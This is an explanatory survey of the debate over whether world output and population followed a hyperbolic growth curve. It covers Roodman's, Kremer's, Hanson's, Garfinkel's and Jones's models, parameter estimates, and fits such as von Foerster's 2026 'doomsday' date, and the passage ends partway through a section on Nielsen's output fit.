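# Does long-run economic history follow a hyperbolic growth curve?

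## The growth curves in dispute

The world economy has grown for most of the past 12,000 years, and its growth has sped up. In 10,000 BCE a few million people lived near subsistence. By 2019 more than seven billion people produced goods and services worth about $74 trillion a year. Early doublings of output took more than a thousand years each, while the most recent took nineteen. Researchers disagree about the shape of this growth curve. The growth rate may have risen continuously with the size of the economy, so that output followed a hyperbola. It may have held steady for long periods and jumped a few times, or it may have jumped only once, around the Industrial Revolution.

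The economist Michael Kremer, in a 1993 paper on population and technology, treats a hyperbola as a good simple description of the record. So does Roodman (2020) in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an essay for the funder Open Philanthropy. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, instead describes a few separate stages of steady growth. Garfinkel (2020) argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a hyperbola.

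The answer matters mainly for forecasts, because curves that look similar over the past diverge over the coming century. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), the technical paper behind the essay, gives a reasonable conventional forecast: world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less as population growth slows and poorer countries finish catching up with richer ones. At 2.5%, output in 2100 would be about seven times that of 2019. The hyperbolic model that Roodman fits to the past instead goes to infinity, with 2047 as the median date. He reads this as a sign that growth could accelerate again, most plausibly through artificial intelligence, or that the human system is unstable and could also collapse, not as a prediction of infinite output. Hanson's stages point, weakly by his own account, to a new stage within a century in which output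 would double in days. If growth jumped only once, history gives much less reason to expect another jump. Forecasts that extend the long-run trend also have to account for the last half-century, when growth lagged far behind that trend, as AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes.

### Output, growth rates and doubling times

Gross world product, or GWP, is the value of the goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Roodman states it in 1990 dollars and also adjusts for differences in price levels between countries. He calculates each figure by multiplying estimated population by estimated output per person. For 10,000 BCE, he multiplies 4 million people by $400 a year, a standard figure for bare subsistence, and gets $1.6 billion.

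The growth rate is the percentage by which GWP rises in a year, and the doubling time is the number of years GWP takes to double at that rate. The doubling time is roughly 69 divided by the growth rate in percent, so at 1% a year GWP doubles in about 69 years. The table below lists seven dates from Roodman's series, with the average growth rate (continuously compounded) between each date and the one before it.

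| Year | GWP (billions of 1990 dollars) | Average growth since the previous date | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 1.6 | – | – |
| 1 CE | 78.4 | 0.04% a year | 1,800 years |
| 1500 | 274 | 0.08% | 830 years |
| 1820 | 741 | 0.3% | 220 years |
| 1913 | 2,767 | 1.4% | 49 years |
| 1950 | 5,318 | 1.8% | 39 years |
| 2019 | 73,640 | 3.8% | 18 years |

Over the whole span, output rose about 46,000-fold, doubling between fifteen and sixteen times. It doubled between five and six times in the first 10,000 years and nearly four times in the 69 years after 1950. Most of the increase came from population growth. Population rose about 1,900-fold, while output per person rose about 24-fold, nearly all of it after 1820.

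Every average rate in the table is higher than the one before it, and all sides have to explain this pattern. However, the figures before 1500 rest on rough population estimates and on incomes that Roodman largely assumed or interpolated, and the 1950–2019 average hides a slowdown within that period.

### Steady growth, stages and a single transition

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes as long as the last. A single exponential curve fits the long record badly. If output had always grown at its 1950–2019 rate of 3.8% a year, it would have been at its 10,000 BCE level as recently as the 1730s. Spreading the whole 46,000-fold rise evenly over 12,000 years gives a rate of about 0.09% a year, which is roughly right for the first fifteen centuries CE but far too low for any period since. Nobody in this dispute defends a single exponential for all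 of history, but it serves as the baseline for statistical tests.

A stage model keeps exponential growth but allows several rates. One version, which Hanson fits to a series covering two million years, adds together several quantities that each grow exponentially at their own rate. The growth rate of the total is the average of these rates, weighted by size. Suppose a farming economy grows at 0.1% a year and a tiny industrial one beside it grows at 4%. When industry makes up 1% of output, the total grows at only 0.14%. Under 120 years later, industry makes up half of output and the total grows at about 2%. The total's growth rate has risen about fifteenfold, although neither part has accelerated. Hanson names three modes, hunting, farming and industry, each of which grew about a hundred times faster than the mode before it.

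In Garfinkel's alternative, which covers only the period since farming began, growth was slow until around 1500, rose over the next few centuries, and then stayed high. He does not insist that the slow era was cleanly exponential. In the discussion under his post, he says the most likely alternative to a hyperbola is that growth in each earlier era was a hard-to-characterize mess with a rough upper limit on its speed. Within the last 12,000 years, his account describes much the same change as Hanson's transition from farming to industry. Hanson, however, also includes the earlier transition from hunting to farming. He looks for a regularity across the sequence and extends it to a possible fourth mode, which someone who regards the industrial transition as a one-off event cannot do.

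The case for a hyperbola depends on which alternative it is compared with. Garfinkel points out that Roodman's work mostly compares hyperbolic growth with a constant growth rate, while his own compares it with a step change around the Industrial Revolution. Roodman's statistical tests decisively reject constant growth, as the table suggests they would, but that is not evidence against a step change. To distinguish a step change from a hyperbola, we need to look at the centuries before 1500, because a hyperbola requires the growth rate to have been rising slowly long before there was any industry. The rise from 0.04% to 0.08% in the table fits a hyperbola, but those rows have the weakest data.

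### The hyperbolic equation

Write y for the size of the economy and t for time. Exponential growth obeys the equation

dy/dt = s·y

where dy/dt is the amount added per year and s is the constant growth rate. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who fitted a hyperbola to world population in 1960, observed that this equation needs no contact between the members of a population. Two groups that each grow at 2% still grow at 2% when one counts them together. People do affect one another, though: they compete for land and they copy each other's inventions. In that case size itself should alter the growth rate. The equation they proposed, in Roodman's notation, adds one number:

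dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Dividing both sides by y gives a growth rate of s·y^B, where B is the scale effect. At B = 0, y^B equals 1 whatever the size of the economy, so the equation reduces to exponential growth. The growth rate rises with output whenever B is above 0.

To solve the equation, follow the quantity y^(−B) in place of y. It shrinks as y grows, and a line of calculus shows that it shrinks by the same amount, sB, every year. Starting from an initial level y₀, this gives

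y = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

A positive quantity that falls by a fixed amount each year reaches zero at a definite date. When y^(−B) reaches zero, y is infinite. That date, the singularity, is

t_c = y₀^(−B) / (s·B)

with time counted from the starting point. An exponential curve also passes every bound eventually, but it has no such date. The word "singularity" here refers to a property of the equation and carries no claim about machines.

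Doubling times show why hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date. Each time output doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^B, so the next doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long. Roodman's preferred estimate of B for world output is 0.55, which makes each doubling take about 68% as long as the one before. If the next doubling takes 20 years, the following ones take about 13.7 years, 9.3 years, 6.4 years and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 20 / (1 − 0.683), or about 63 years. After ten doublings, the economy is about a thousand times larger and less than a year and a half is left, so nearly all the growth in absolute terms comes at the very end.

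The curve in this example begins with growth of about 2.9% a year, which is also the 2019 growth rate in Roodman's series. On a hyperbola, the number of years left before the curve reaches infinity equals 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate, so a forecaster can compute the date from those two numbers alone.

### How a hyperbola becomes a straight line

The most striking evidence for a hyperbola comes from Roodman, who graphs the same GWP series in three ways. On ordinary axes, the curve is flat for millennia and then nearly vertical. The second graph uses a logarithmic vertical axis, so each tenfold rise in output takes up the same height. Exponential growth would appear as a straight line on this graph, but the data bend well away from one. The third graph also uses a logarithmic scale for time, measured as years remaining before 2047, so the steps from 10,000 years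 to 1,000, from 1,000 to 100, and from 100 to 10 have equal width. The points now fall close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as only small deviations from it.

The algebra explains why. The solution above can also be written in terms of the time remaining:

y = (s·B·(t_c − t))^(−1/B)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log y = constant − (1/B)·log(t_c − t)

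so a hyperbola, plotted as the logarithm of output against the logarithm of the years remaining, is a straight line with steepness 1/B. At B = 0.55 the steepness is about 1.8, and every tenfold cut in the time remaining multiplies output by about 66. The line runs off the edge of the page and never arrives at the end date. Roodman follows it to $500 trillion in 2037, $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046 and $1.9 quintillion eleven months after that.

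This way of plotting can make the fit look better than it is, partly because some of the straightness comes from the choice of end date. The horizontal axis needs such a date, and the analyst gets it from the data. A date that is too late makes the recent points curve upwards, while one that is too early makes them flatten out. Roodman used 2047 because his model produced that date when fitted to the same series. He suspects that in 1960 von Foerster and his colleagues settled on their date first, somewhat informally, and fitted the line afterwards.

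Large errors are also hard to see on these scales. Output in the series spans nearly five powers of ten, so an error of a factor of two moves a point by only about 6% of the graph's height. Steepness is just as hard to judge by eye. With 2047 as the end date, the line has a steepness of 0.95 between the table's figures for 1 CE and 1500 and 2.5 between those for 1820 and 1913, whereas a true hyperbola would have the same steepness throughout. The straight line with B = 0.55 implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, more than twice the actual rate, but on the graph this looks like a slight droop at the end.

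A third difficulty is that a stage model can produce much the same picture. A single exponential on these axes climbs steeply at first and then levels off as the end date approaches. Several in succession, each much faster than the last, make waves around a rising line. Hanson thinks these waves need explaining, though they look like noise to someone who believes in the hyperbola.

There is still a case for compressing the early millennia on the graph. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Garfinkel's post, argued that if growth has accelerated continuously, then the years from 1500 to 2000, the years from 10,000 BCE to 1500, and everything before 10,000 BCE are about equally informative. The middle period should then get about a third of the graph, however many centuries it contains. This is reasonable if continuous acceleration is the more likely account, as Christiano believes.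 But a reader deciding between that account and a step change would want to see the centuries before 1500 at a larger scale, because the two accounts differ most there.

### Proportional growth and hyperbolic growth

Much of the argument conflates two claims about B. One is that B equals 1, so the growth rate rises in proportion to output and an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The other is only that B is above 0, so a larger economy grows faster by some amount. Garfinkel states his hypothesis in the proportional form and credits it to Kremer. In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Roodman objected that this wording was too precise, because a growth rate proportional to output is one of many cases his own equation allows.

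Any B above 0 gives a singularity, but a smaller B delays it. In the earlier example of an economy whose next doubling will take 20 years, if B = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the last and the curve reaches infinity in 40 years. At B = 0.55 it takes 63 years, and at B = 0.1 about 300. A weak scale effect could therefore hold true of history and still be almost no help in predicting growth this century.

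The figures in the table do not fit exact proportionality well. Typical output between 1950 and 2019 was well over a thousand times typical output between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE. At B = 1, the growth rate should also have risen more than a thousandfold, but it rose about a hundredfold. A rise of that size implies a B of around 0.6, close to the value Roodman estimates with a more careful method, though the comparison depends heavily on the ancient figures.

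Evidence against proportional growth can therefore be consistent with hyperbolic growth. In the same discussion, Garfinkel reports that he fitted an equation of this form to world population up to 1700 and found a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.5 for the scale effect, B. He puts little weight on the exercise because the data are so poor. Taken at face value, the range rules out B = 1 but includes both 0, which is exponential growth, and values almost as high as Roodman's estimate for output.

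## Theories of accelerating and steady growth

If the ancient figures are consistent with a scale effect anywhere from zero to about a half, theory might narrow the range. Most theories in this dispute build on the same feedback loop: more people produce more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. This loop can produce hyperbolic growth, but if ideas get hard enough to find, or land gets scarce enough, it produces steady exponential growth or even a slowdown instead.

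### Why ideas differ from other inputs

Any number of farmers can copy the design of a plough without leaving less for the inventor, although only one farmer can use a particular plough at a time. Economists call goods like the design nonrival. Following earlier work by Kenneth Arrow and Paul Romer, Kremer notes in *Population Growth and Technological Change* that an invention therefore costs the same to make whether a hundred people use it or a hundred million.

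If a village doubles its workers, fields and tools, it can at least build a copy of itself next door that uses the same methods, so output doubles. The lecture notes *Michael Kremer's Population-Breeds-Ideas Model* use this replication argument to justify the usual assumption that output rises in proportion to the ordinary inputs. Better methods raise output further, so doubling people, capital and ideas together more than doubles output, unless something else holds it back.

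Land can keep growth from accelerating because the world's supply of it is fixed. Kremer's "generous" estimate of land's share of output in a poor farming economy is about a third. At that share, twice as many people using the same land and methods produce only about 59% more, so income per person falls by about a fifth. Growth accelerates only if new ideas raise output by more than enough to offset this loss.

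### Kremer's model

Kremer starts with an equation for output:

Y = A·P^(1−λ)·T^λ

Y is output, A is the level of technology, P is population, T is land and λ is land's share of output. Since the amount of land never changes, Kremer sets T to 1. Dividing by P then gives income per person:

Y/P = A / P^λ

He adds the assumption that Thomas Malthus made famous: population grows when income is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below. To keep the algebra simple, Kremer lets population adjust instantly, so that income per person never leaves the subsistence level, ȳ. Setting A/P^λ equal to ȳ gives the population that a level of technology can support:

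P = (A/ȳ)^(1/λ)

With a land share of one third, the exponent is 3, so doubling technology supports eight times as many people. Population grows 1/λ times as fast as technology, where λ is the land share.

What remains is to explain where technology comes from. Following Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon, Kremer gives every person the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, and lets each invention raise technology by a given percentage. The growth rate of technology is then g·P, where g measures one person's research productivity. Combining this with the previous step gives

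growth rate of P = (1/λ) × growth rate of A = (g/λ)·P

The population growth rate is proportional to population, which is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1. Total output follows the same curve because income per person is constant. For example, suppose a world of 5 million people improves its technology by 0.01% a year. With a land share of one third, its population grows by 0.03% a year. Once the population reaches 50 million, technology improves by 0.1% a year and population grows by 0.3%.

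In Kremer's model, all the acceleration comes from the link between population and technological progress. If technology improved at a constant rate regardless of population, population would grow exponentially. If technology never improved, population would level off, as animal populations do on a fixed food supply. Kremer tests his prediction by running regressions on world population and comparing societies that had no contact with one another.

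The relevant population is everyone whose ideas can eventually spread to everyone else, so the model does not imply that populous countries should be rich. Belgium, for example, had fewer people than Zaire but could draw on inventions from at least as many, Kremer notes. He also considers whether crowding could make people too poor to invent. If land's share of output is one third, extra people would reduce total invention only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. In his model, crowding does not cause this problem over the long run, because population grows in response to better technology and leaves income per person unchanged.

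### When the feedback produces a hyperbola

Postwar data are awkward for the simple model. World population more than doubled between 1950 and 1990, so technology should have been improving more than twice as fast by the end of the period, yet productivity growth held steady or fell. The economist Charles Jones raised this objection in 1992 and proposed a more flexible equation, which Kremer adopts and extends:

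growth rate of A = g·P^ψ·A^(φ−1)

The exponent ψ (psi) measures how research output responds to population. It is 1 if twice as many people produce twice as many ideas, less than 1 if they duplicate one another's work, and more than 1 if larger populations allow more specialization and contact. The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing technology affects further progress. If φ is 1, the same research effort always yields the same percentage improvement. If φ is less than 1, ideas get harder to find, and each 1% rise in technology reduces the growth from a given research effort by about (1−φ)%.

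In the subsistence world A is proportional to P^λ, so we can replace A in the equation and find how population growth depends on population alone. It is proportional to P raised to the power

B = ψ − (1−φ)·λ

A doubling of population multiplies research output by 2^ψ. But population can double only after technology has risen by a factor of 2^λ, which uses up the easier ideas and makes further progress harder. This effect is weaker when the land share is small, because a modest improvement in technology can then feed many more people. Growth is hyperbolic when ψ exceeds (1−φ)·λ.

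Kremer considers the case where each invention adds a fixed amount to technology, so that φ = 0 and ψ = 1. With a land share of one third, B is two thirds. If the model also includes capital, which people can accumulate as output grows, land's share is smaller. Kremer tries a land share of 0.1, which raises B to 0.9.

His final values are φ = 2/5 and ψ = 6/5, which make B exactly 1. They do not independently support a hyperbola, because he derived them partly by requiring B to equal 1, on the grounds that population growth had been roughly proportional to population. He also required the model to match modern growth, with technology improving by 2% a year while population grows by 1%.

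He also uses modern growth to reject a rival explanation, in which technology speeds up by itself and population merely follows. Reproducing the population record with ψ = 0 would require a φ of about 4. Technology roughly doubled in the postwar period, so with φ = 4 it should have come to grow eight times as fast, which did not happen.

A more direct way to estimate φ is to measure research effort and what it yields. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, did this for a range of industries, products and firms. They found that research effort was rising substantially while research productivity was falling sharply. For instance, keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, they estimate 1−φ at 3.1. They adjusted research spending for the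 wages of skilled workers. Roodman adjusted it for consumer prices instead, to fit a model in which research uses up output in general, and got 4.0.

The table gives the B that follows from several values of 1−φ, with ψ set to 1.

| 1−φ | Land share 0.1 | Land share 0.2 | Land share 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (each invention adds a fixed amount) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 3.1 (Bloom and colleagues) | 0.69 | 0.38 | −0.03 |
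| 4.0 (Roodman's recalculation) | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.33 |

If 1−φ is 3.1 and the land share is one third, population grows almost exactly exponentially rather than hyperbolically. If 1−φ is 4.0, growth slows as population rises. A land share of 0.1 gives a clear hyperbola in every row. With 1−φ at 3.1, B reaches the 0.55 that Roodman estimates for world output if the land share is about 0.15. Changing ψ makes little difference to whether B is positive, because if duplication puts ψ below 1, the same modern data imply a lower 1−φ in roughly the same proportion.

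Garfinkel makes this kind of objection in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. He reports that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if a key parameter is estimated from recent data, so the result depends on the estimation method. The table supports this for a land share near a third.

Roodman replied in the comments that any B above zero is enough for a singularity. This does not answer the objection, because at a land share of one third both modern estimates of 1−φ put B below zero, one slightly and the other clearly. In his technical paper, which came out before Garfinkel's post, Roodman discusses the estimate by Bloom and colleagues and argues that falling returns to research are compatible with accelerating growth, because ideas add to output on top of what people and capital contribute. In his worked example, the feedback is strong enough for growth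 to run away as long as 1−φ is below 10, which is well above 4.0. But the example gives natural resources a share of only 0.1. If their share were one third, 1−φ would have to be below 3, and both estimates, 3.1 and 4.0, are above that.

Much therefore depends on how important fixed resources were in the past. Kremer thinks a third is on the high side because landlords in sharecropping usually took less than half the crop, and some people worked outside farming even in very poor economies. The argument for 0.1 relies on capital having been important in production, whereas the lecture notes leave capital out of the model on the presumption that tools mattered little before industry. But livestock, buildings and irrigation works are also capital, and farmers who could clear new land did not have a fixed supply of it. A share between 0.1 and a third probably describes a farming economy best,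 and it makes B positive but possibly small.

The research estimate is also an unreliable guide to antiquity. It comes from the United States between 1930 and 2015, when much invention took place in organized laboratories, and nobody has a comparable measurement for ancient farmers and smiths. Kremer's method uses data from the right era but assumes the pattern in dispute.

More broadly, Garfinkel finds it hard to believe that growth was faster in 1950 than in 10,000 BCE mainly because there were more people to have ideas. He imagines the hunter-gatherers of 10,000 BCE with today's population, though he thinks this pushes the theory further than is fair. If ideas get even slightly harder to find, the theory implies that those hunter-gatherers would soon innovate faster than we do. Roodman answers that economists count institutions and culture as part of technology, and that a larger population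 means more societies trying out different arrangements for others to copy. This broader definition makes the theory more believable but harder to test, because A then covers almost anything that affects output, and nobody can measure it independently for the ancient world.

### Why steady growth is a special case

Kremer's model has one stock of technology and a population that follows it. Roodman's technical paper extends the idea to any number of inputs, all of which depend on output. His example has technology, capital, population and education (human capital), along with a fixed stock of natural resources. Each input that can grow obeys the same equation:

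dyᵢ/dt = sᵢ·A^(φᵢ)·Y + δᵢ·yᵢ

Here yᵢ is the amount of the input and sᵢ is the fraction of output that people invest in it. Technology can make that investment more or less effective through the factor A^(φᵢ). The last term, in which δᵢ is normally negative, covers losses as machines wear out, people die and skills disappear.

Dividing the equation by yᵢ gives the input's growth rate, which depends on the ratio of output to the existing amount of that input. For growth to be steady, this ratio (adjusted for technology's effect) has to stay constant for every input. If the combined returns are even slightly too strong, output grows faster than the inputs and growth accelerates, while if they are too weak, growth fades. Constant positive growth requires the exponents to satisfy an exact equality, which Roodman considers unrealistic. He concludes that a fully connected system normally either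 explodes or decays.

The standard growth model, which Robert Solow published in 1956, avoids this problem by making only capital depend on output. Population and technology grow at constant rates that the modeller chooses. Because capital has diminishing returns, its growth cannot keep accelerating, and it ends up growing at the same rate as output. The model's steady growth therefore results from the constant rates it assumes. Solow wrote in 2000 that the steady state was a reasonable place for growth theory to start but "may be a dangerous place for it to end".

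Roodman ran two simulations of his own system. Both start with population at 1 and with technology, capital and education at a much lower common value. When that value is 0.03117, the economy barely changes for a very long time and then explodes around 1800. When it is 0.03107, about 0.3% lower, losses outpace investment and the economy sinks into a poverty trap. Roodman chose the higher value to put the explosion near the Industrial Revolution, so the date is not evidence for the theory. The simulations show that a long period of near-stagnation can precede an explosion without any change in the underlying rules, and that the outcome can depend on tiny differences at the start.

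Income per person in the United States has grown steadily, averaging 1.7% a year since 1820, even though the equality that steady growth requires may be implausible. Jones has proposed population growth as the most natural source of steady growth, since the number of potential inventors then rises at a constant rate. Roodman finds this sensible but notes that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s without a matching fall in income growth.

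Bloom and colleagues' findings suggest one way to reconcile these facts. Research effort rose fast enough to offset the falling productivity of research, so growth held up even as population growth slowed. On this account, steady growth depends on two trends that happened to cancel, and it could end if research effort stopped rising. Roodman considers it possible that two centuries of steady growth are a temporary departure from a longer acceleration, or a stage on the way to slower growth.

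### Acceleration without a singularity

Whether an accelerating economy reaches infinity at a finite date depends partly on the form of the equation. In 1988, the demographer Ronald Lee built a model in which population and technology grow together on a fixed stock of resources, as they do in Kremer's later model. According to Roodman, the main mathematical difference is that growth rates depend on the logarithms of population and technology in Lee's model and on their powers in Kremer's.

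If a single quantity's growth rate is proportional to its logarithm, for example, each doubling adds the same amount to the growth rate. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the next ones take roughly 50, 33 and 25 years, and so on. The sum of these intervals grows without limit, whereas the doubling times on a hyperbola have a finite sum. Lee's solution is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself can grow exponentially. Output can therefore grow at an ever-increasing rate without reaching infinity on any date.

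Kremer acknowledges that he and Lee both chose their formulas to make the mathematics tractable, but he criticizes Lee's economics. Lee followed Ester Boserup's argument that people adopt new technology when overcrowding forces them to. Kremer objects that people would then have tried less hard to invent as they became richer, whereas income and the pace of invention rose together.

### How the demographic transition ends the acceleration

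Kremer's model does not lead to a singularity once he drops the unrealistic assumption that population adjusts instantly. In the full version, populations shrink when people are very poor and grow faster as incomes rise, but beyond a certain income, further gains reduce population growth.

At first, technology improves slowly and population nearly keeps up. As invention speeds up, population can keep pace only by growing faster, which requires people to be somewhat better off, so income rises slowly. Eventually technology improves faster than population can grow even at its maximum rate, and income rises rapidly. Population growth then falls as part of the demographic transition, in which death rates drop first and birth rates drop later.

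After the transition, extra output no longer leads to extra people. Technology may continue to accelerate for a while because the population is still growing. But if φ is below 1 and population growth settles at a constant rate n, technology growth settles at ψ·n/(1−φ). With Kremer's values, 1% population growth supports 2% growth in technology. If the population stops growing, this steady growth in technology eventually fades too. A hyperbola can therefore describe thousands of years of history without giving reason to expect explosive growth afterwards.

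*Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999), a working paper that led to a journal article in 2001, extends this account by modeling births and deaths in more detail. Better living standards reduce mortality and affect births in two ways. When very poor parents earn more, they can afford more children after buying necessities. At higher wages, parents lose more earnings when they spend time raising children, so they have fewer children. In the version that Jones fitted to a handful of observations and rough guesses, population growth is near zero at $250 of income per person, approaches 2% a year at a few thousand dollars, and drops below 1% at $20,000.

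Incomes rise in Jones's model only if ψ/(1−φ) exceeds land's share of output, which is also Kremer's condition for a positive B. Otherwise, technology and population can grow forever while people stay near subsistence. If the estimate of 3.1 and a land share of one third held for all of history, the condition would fail, and something outside the feedback would have to explain modern prosperity. Possible explanations include a fall in the importance of land or a large rise in the share of people doing research. Jones uses φ = 1/2, ψ = 3/4 and a land share of one third, which easily satisfy the condition. By Kremer's formula, these values imply a B of about 0.58 in the subsistence era, close to Roodman's estimate for world output.

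Starting in 25,000 BCE, Jones's model produces thousands of years of very slow growth and then a sharp rise around the time of the Industrial Revolution, but it overpredicts population along the way. To match Kremer's population figures exactly, Jones lets the share of output going to inventors vary over time. He interprets this share as a measure of property rights and other institutions that reward invention. In periods when population stagnated or fell, he also lowers productivity to represent wars, plagues and famines.

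In the adjusted simulation, people produce about 110,000 times as many new ideas per year in the twentieth century as in the period from 25,000 to 10,000 BCE. Jones divides the increase into three factors:

| Source of the increase | Factor |
|---|---|
| Larger population | 108 |
| Earlier discoveries making research easier | about 4 |
| Larger share of output rewarding inventors | 245 |

The institutional factor is the largest but the least certain. Jones solved for the inventors' share of output that would reproduce the population record, so the estimate also reflects errors in that record and anything else the model leaves out. He had to assume the share for the twentieth century, and he chose 5%. Before 1900, population and institutions contribute about equally, and most of the difference between their total contributions comes from the jump to 5%.

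Without that jump, the simulated Industrial Revolution comes more than 300 years later. Jones concludes that some industrial revolution was inevitable, at least for parameter values like his, but not the one that happened. This is a compromise between the two accounts of history, since feedback produces a long acceleration and a change in institutions explains much of its timing.

Growth in income per person also peaks in his simulation, at about 2.5% a year around 2125. It then declines gradually because he assumes that population growth eventually falls to zero. Jones warns against taking these projections seriously, and the timing is already wrong for population growth, which peaks in 2025 in the simulation but peaked in the 1960s in reality.

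### Education and fewer children

Other economists put education at the centre of the transition. Oded Galor and David Weil's "unified growth theory", published in 2000, is meant to explain the Malthusian era, the Industrial Revolution and the demographic transition with a single set of relationships between fertility, education, technology and land. As Roodman describes it, schooling brings little advantage while technology changes slowly, and higher output mostly leads to more children. Once technology changes quickly, parents have reason to raise fewer children and educate them better.

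Galor later argued that this shift from the number of children to their education was the main cause of the fall in birth rates. Jones's model produces the fall without this shift, through falling mortality and the rising value of parents' time. Both mechanisms could have operated together, and each produces a worldwide fall in fertility like the one from about five children per woman in the early 1950s to about two and a half by the late 2010s.

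Unified growth theory belongs to a larger group of models in which economies grow in distinct phases. Many of these models have two ways of producing things, such as farming and manufacturing, and people move from one to the other as technology improves. In some, including Galor and Weil's, forces present from the beginning lead to an industrial revolution without any outside push. Jones contrasts these with a 1998 model by Robert Lucas, in which industrial growth starts only with an outside increase in the return to education. Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Robert Tamura had earlier proposed a model with a low-income and a high-income equilibrium, in which luck can determine which one an economy reaches. A jump in growth rates is therefore compatible with several theories, and we cannot tell from the jump alone whether a long acceleration came before it.

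These theories also differ on whether the demographic transition ended acceleration or only changed its form. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that for most of the past 10,000 years, labour, capital and technology all grew in response to output and together had increasing returns. The transition then broke the link from output to labour, a link that AI might restore by substituting for workers. In Roodman's example, by contrast, better technology reduces investment in population but increases investment in education. He assumes, for illustration, that the two effects are equal and opposite, so the loss of future workers does not stop explosive growth. This would require schooling to keep making up for missing workers indefinitely, although each person has limited years to learn and then use what they have learned.

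## Hyperbolic fits to world population and output

In November 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot published a hyperbola for world population in *Science* that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Researchers have since also fitted hyperbolas to world output, and the curves for world totals reach infinity at dates from 1972 to the late 2070s. Most of these fits relate size to the date. Kremer's regressions relate growth to size, which tests the theory more directly but still leaves the centuries before 1700 in doubt.

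### The 2026 date

Von Foerster and his colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and dropped any that seemed to copy one another. They then used least squares, which picks the constants that make the squared gaps between curve and data as small as possible. The result was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. They put a margin of 5.5 years on the date. The exponent is 1/B, so B is about 1.01 and the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to population. The curve typically missed their data by about 7%.

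Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that people, unlike most species, could outweigh the effects of crowding by communicating and cooperating, but they did not expect an infinite population. They wanted governments to hold the average family to a little over two children. They chose 13 November as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday, as Yakovenko (2025) notes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*.

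The table compares the formula with later population estimates, both at mid-year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula relative to actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% too low |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 10% too low |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4% too low |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 15% too high |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.8 | 3.7 times too high |
| 2023 | 53.8 | 8.1 | 6.7 times too high |

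For three decades the forecast was too low, because population grew by about 2% a year in the 1960s while the formula implied little more than 1.5%. Willms, in the talk abstract *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, points out that population was still above the forecast in 1994, halfway to the doomsday date. But with the published constants, the forecast roughly matched the actual population by then, and soon far exceeded it. For mid-2023 the formula implies growth of 29% a year. Actual growth was a little under 1%, and at that rate the population would rise from 8.06 billion in 2023 to about 8.3 billion in November 2026.

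How well the formula fits the distant past depends on whose population estimates one uses. In the series Kremer later assembled, world population was 170 million in 1 CE, while the formula gives 95 million. For 10,000 BCE, well before the period used for the fit, Kremer's series has 4 million and the formula gives 16 million. The 7% error therefore measures the curve's fit to 24 particular estimates, and the curve fits other reasonable estimates less well.

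### When the hyperbola begins

Two recent studies find a good hyperbola only in the last three centuries. Yakovenko uses an equation in which the growth rate has a constant part and a part proportional to population:

growth rate = 1/T + N/C

Growth is exponential while population is small and the constant part dominates, then becomes hyperbolic as population grows and the other part dominates. He finds that population grew at a steady rate of about 0.036% a year from 10,000 to about 3000 BCE. Growth then accelerated gently, on a path that would have reached infinity in the year 3130. Around 1693, the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled, and population moved onto a much steeper hyperbola with a singularity in 2030. He attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and the use of fossil fuels.

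Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, plot the growth rate against population. They find hyperbolic growth from about 1680 to 1966, again with the fitted curve reaching infinity in 2026, followed by a steady fall in the growth rate. Before 1680, they find nearly constant growth rates from 5500 to 1700 BCE, from 700 to 200 BCE and from 1100 to 1680 CE, with periods of accelerating growth in between. To produce the 206 points on their graph, they merged estimates from many sources, removed those that looked badly wrong, and smoothed the rest until they could calculate a growth rate at every point, so the points are not separate observations. The smoothing may have produced some of the turns in the early part of the graph.

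Both studies are more consistent with a transition around the start of the industrial era than with one hyperbola for all of history. They also do not support a simple jump to a new constant growth rate, because the rate kept rising for more than 250 years after the transition.

Yakovenko also replaces the singularity with a peak, using a formula that physicists apply to quantities that approach zero without reaching it. His curve peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030. If population grew 0.9% a year, it would have passed that level around the end of 2025.

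### Fits to world output

Nielsen (2016), in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, reaches the opposite conclusion about the Industrial Revolution. He uses the historical output figures of the economist Angus Maddison and assumes that B is 1. In that case the reciprocal of output, 1/GWP, falls along a straight line:

1/GWP = 0.01684 − 0.000008539·t

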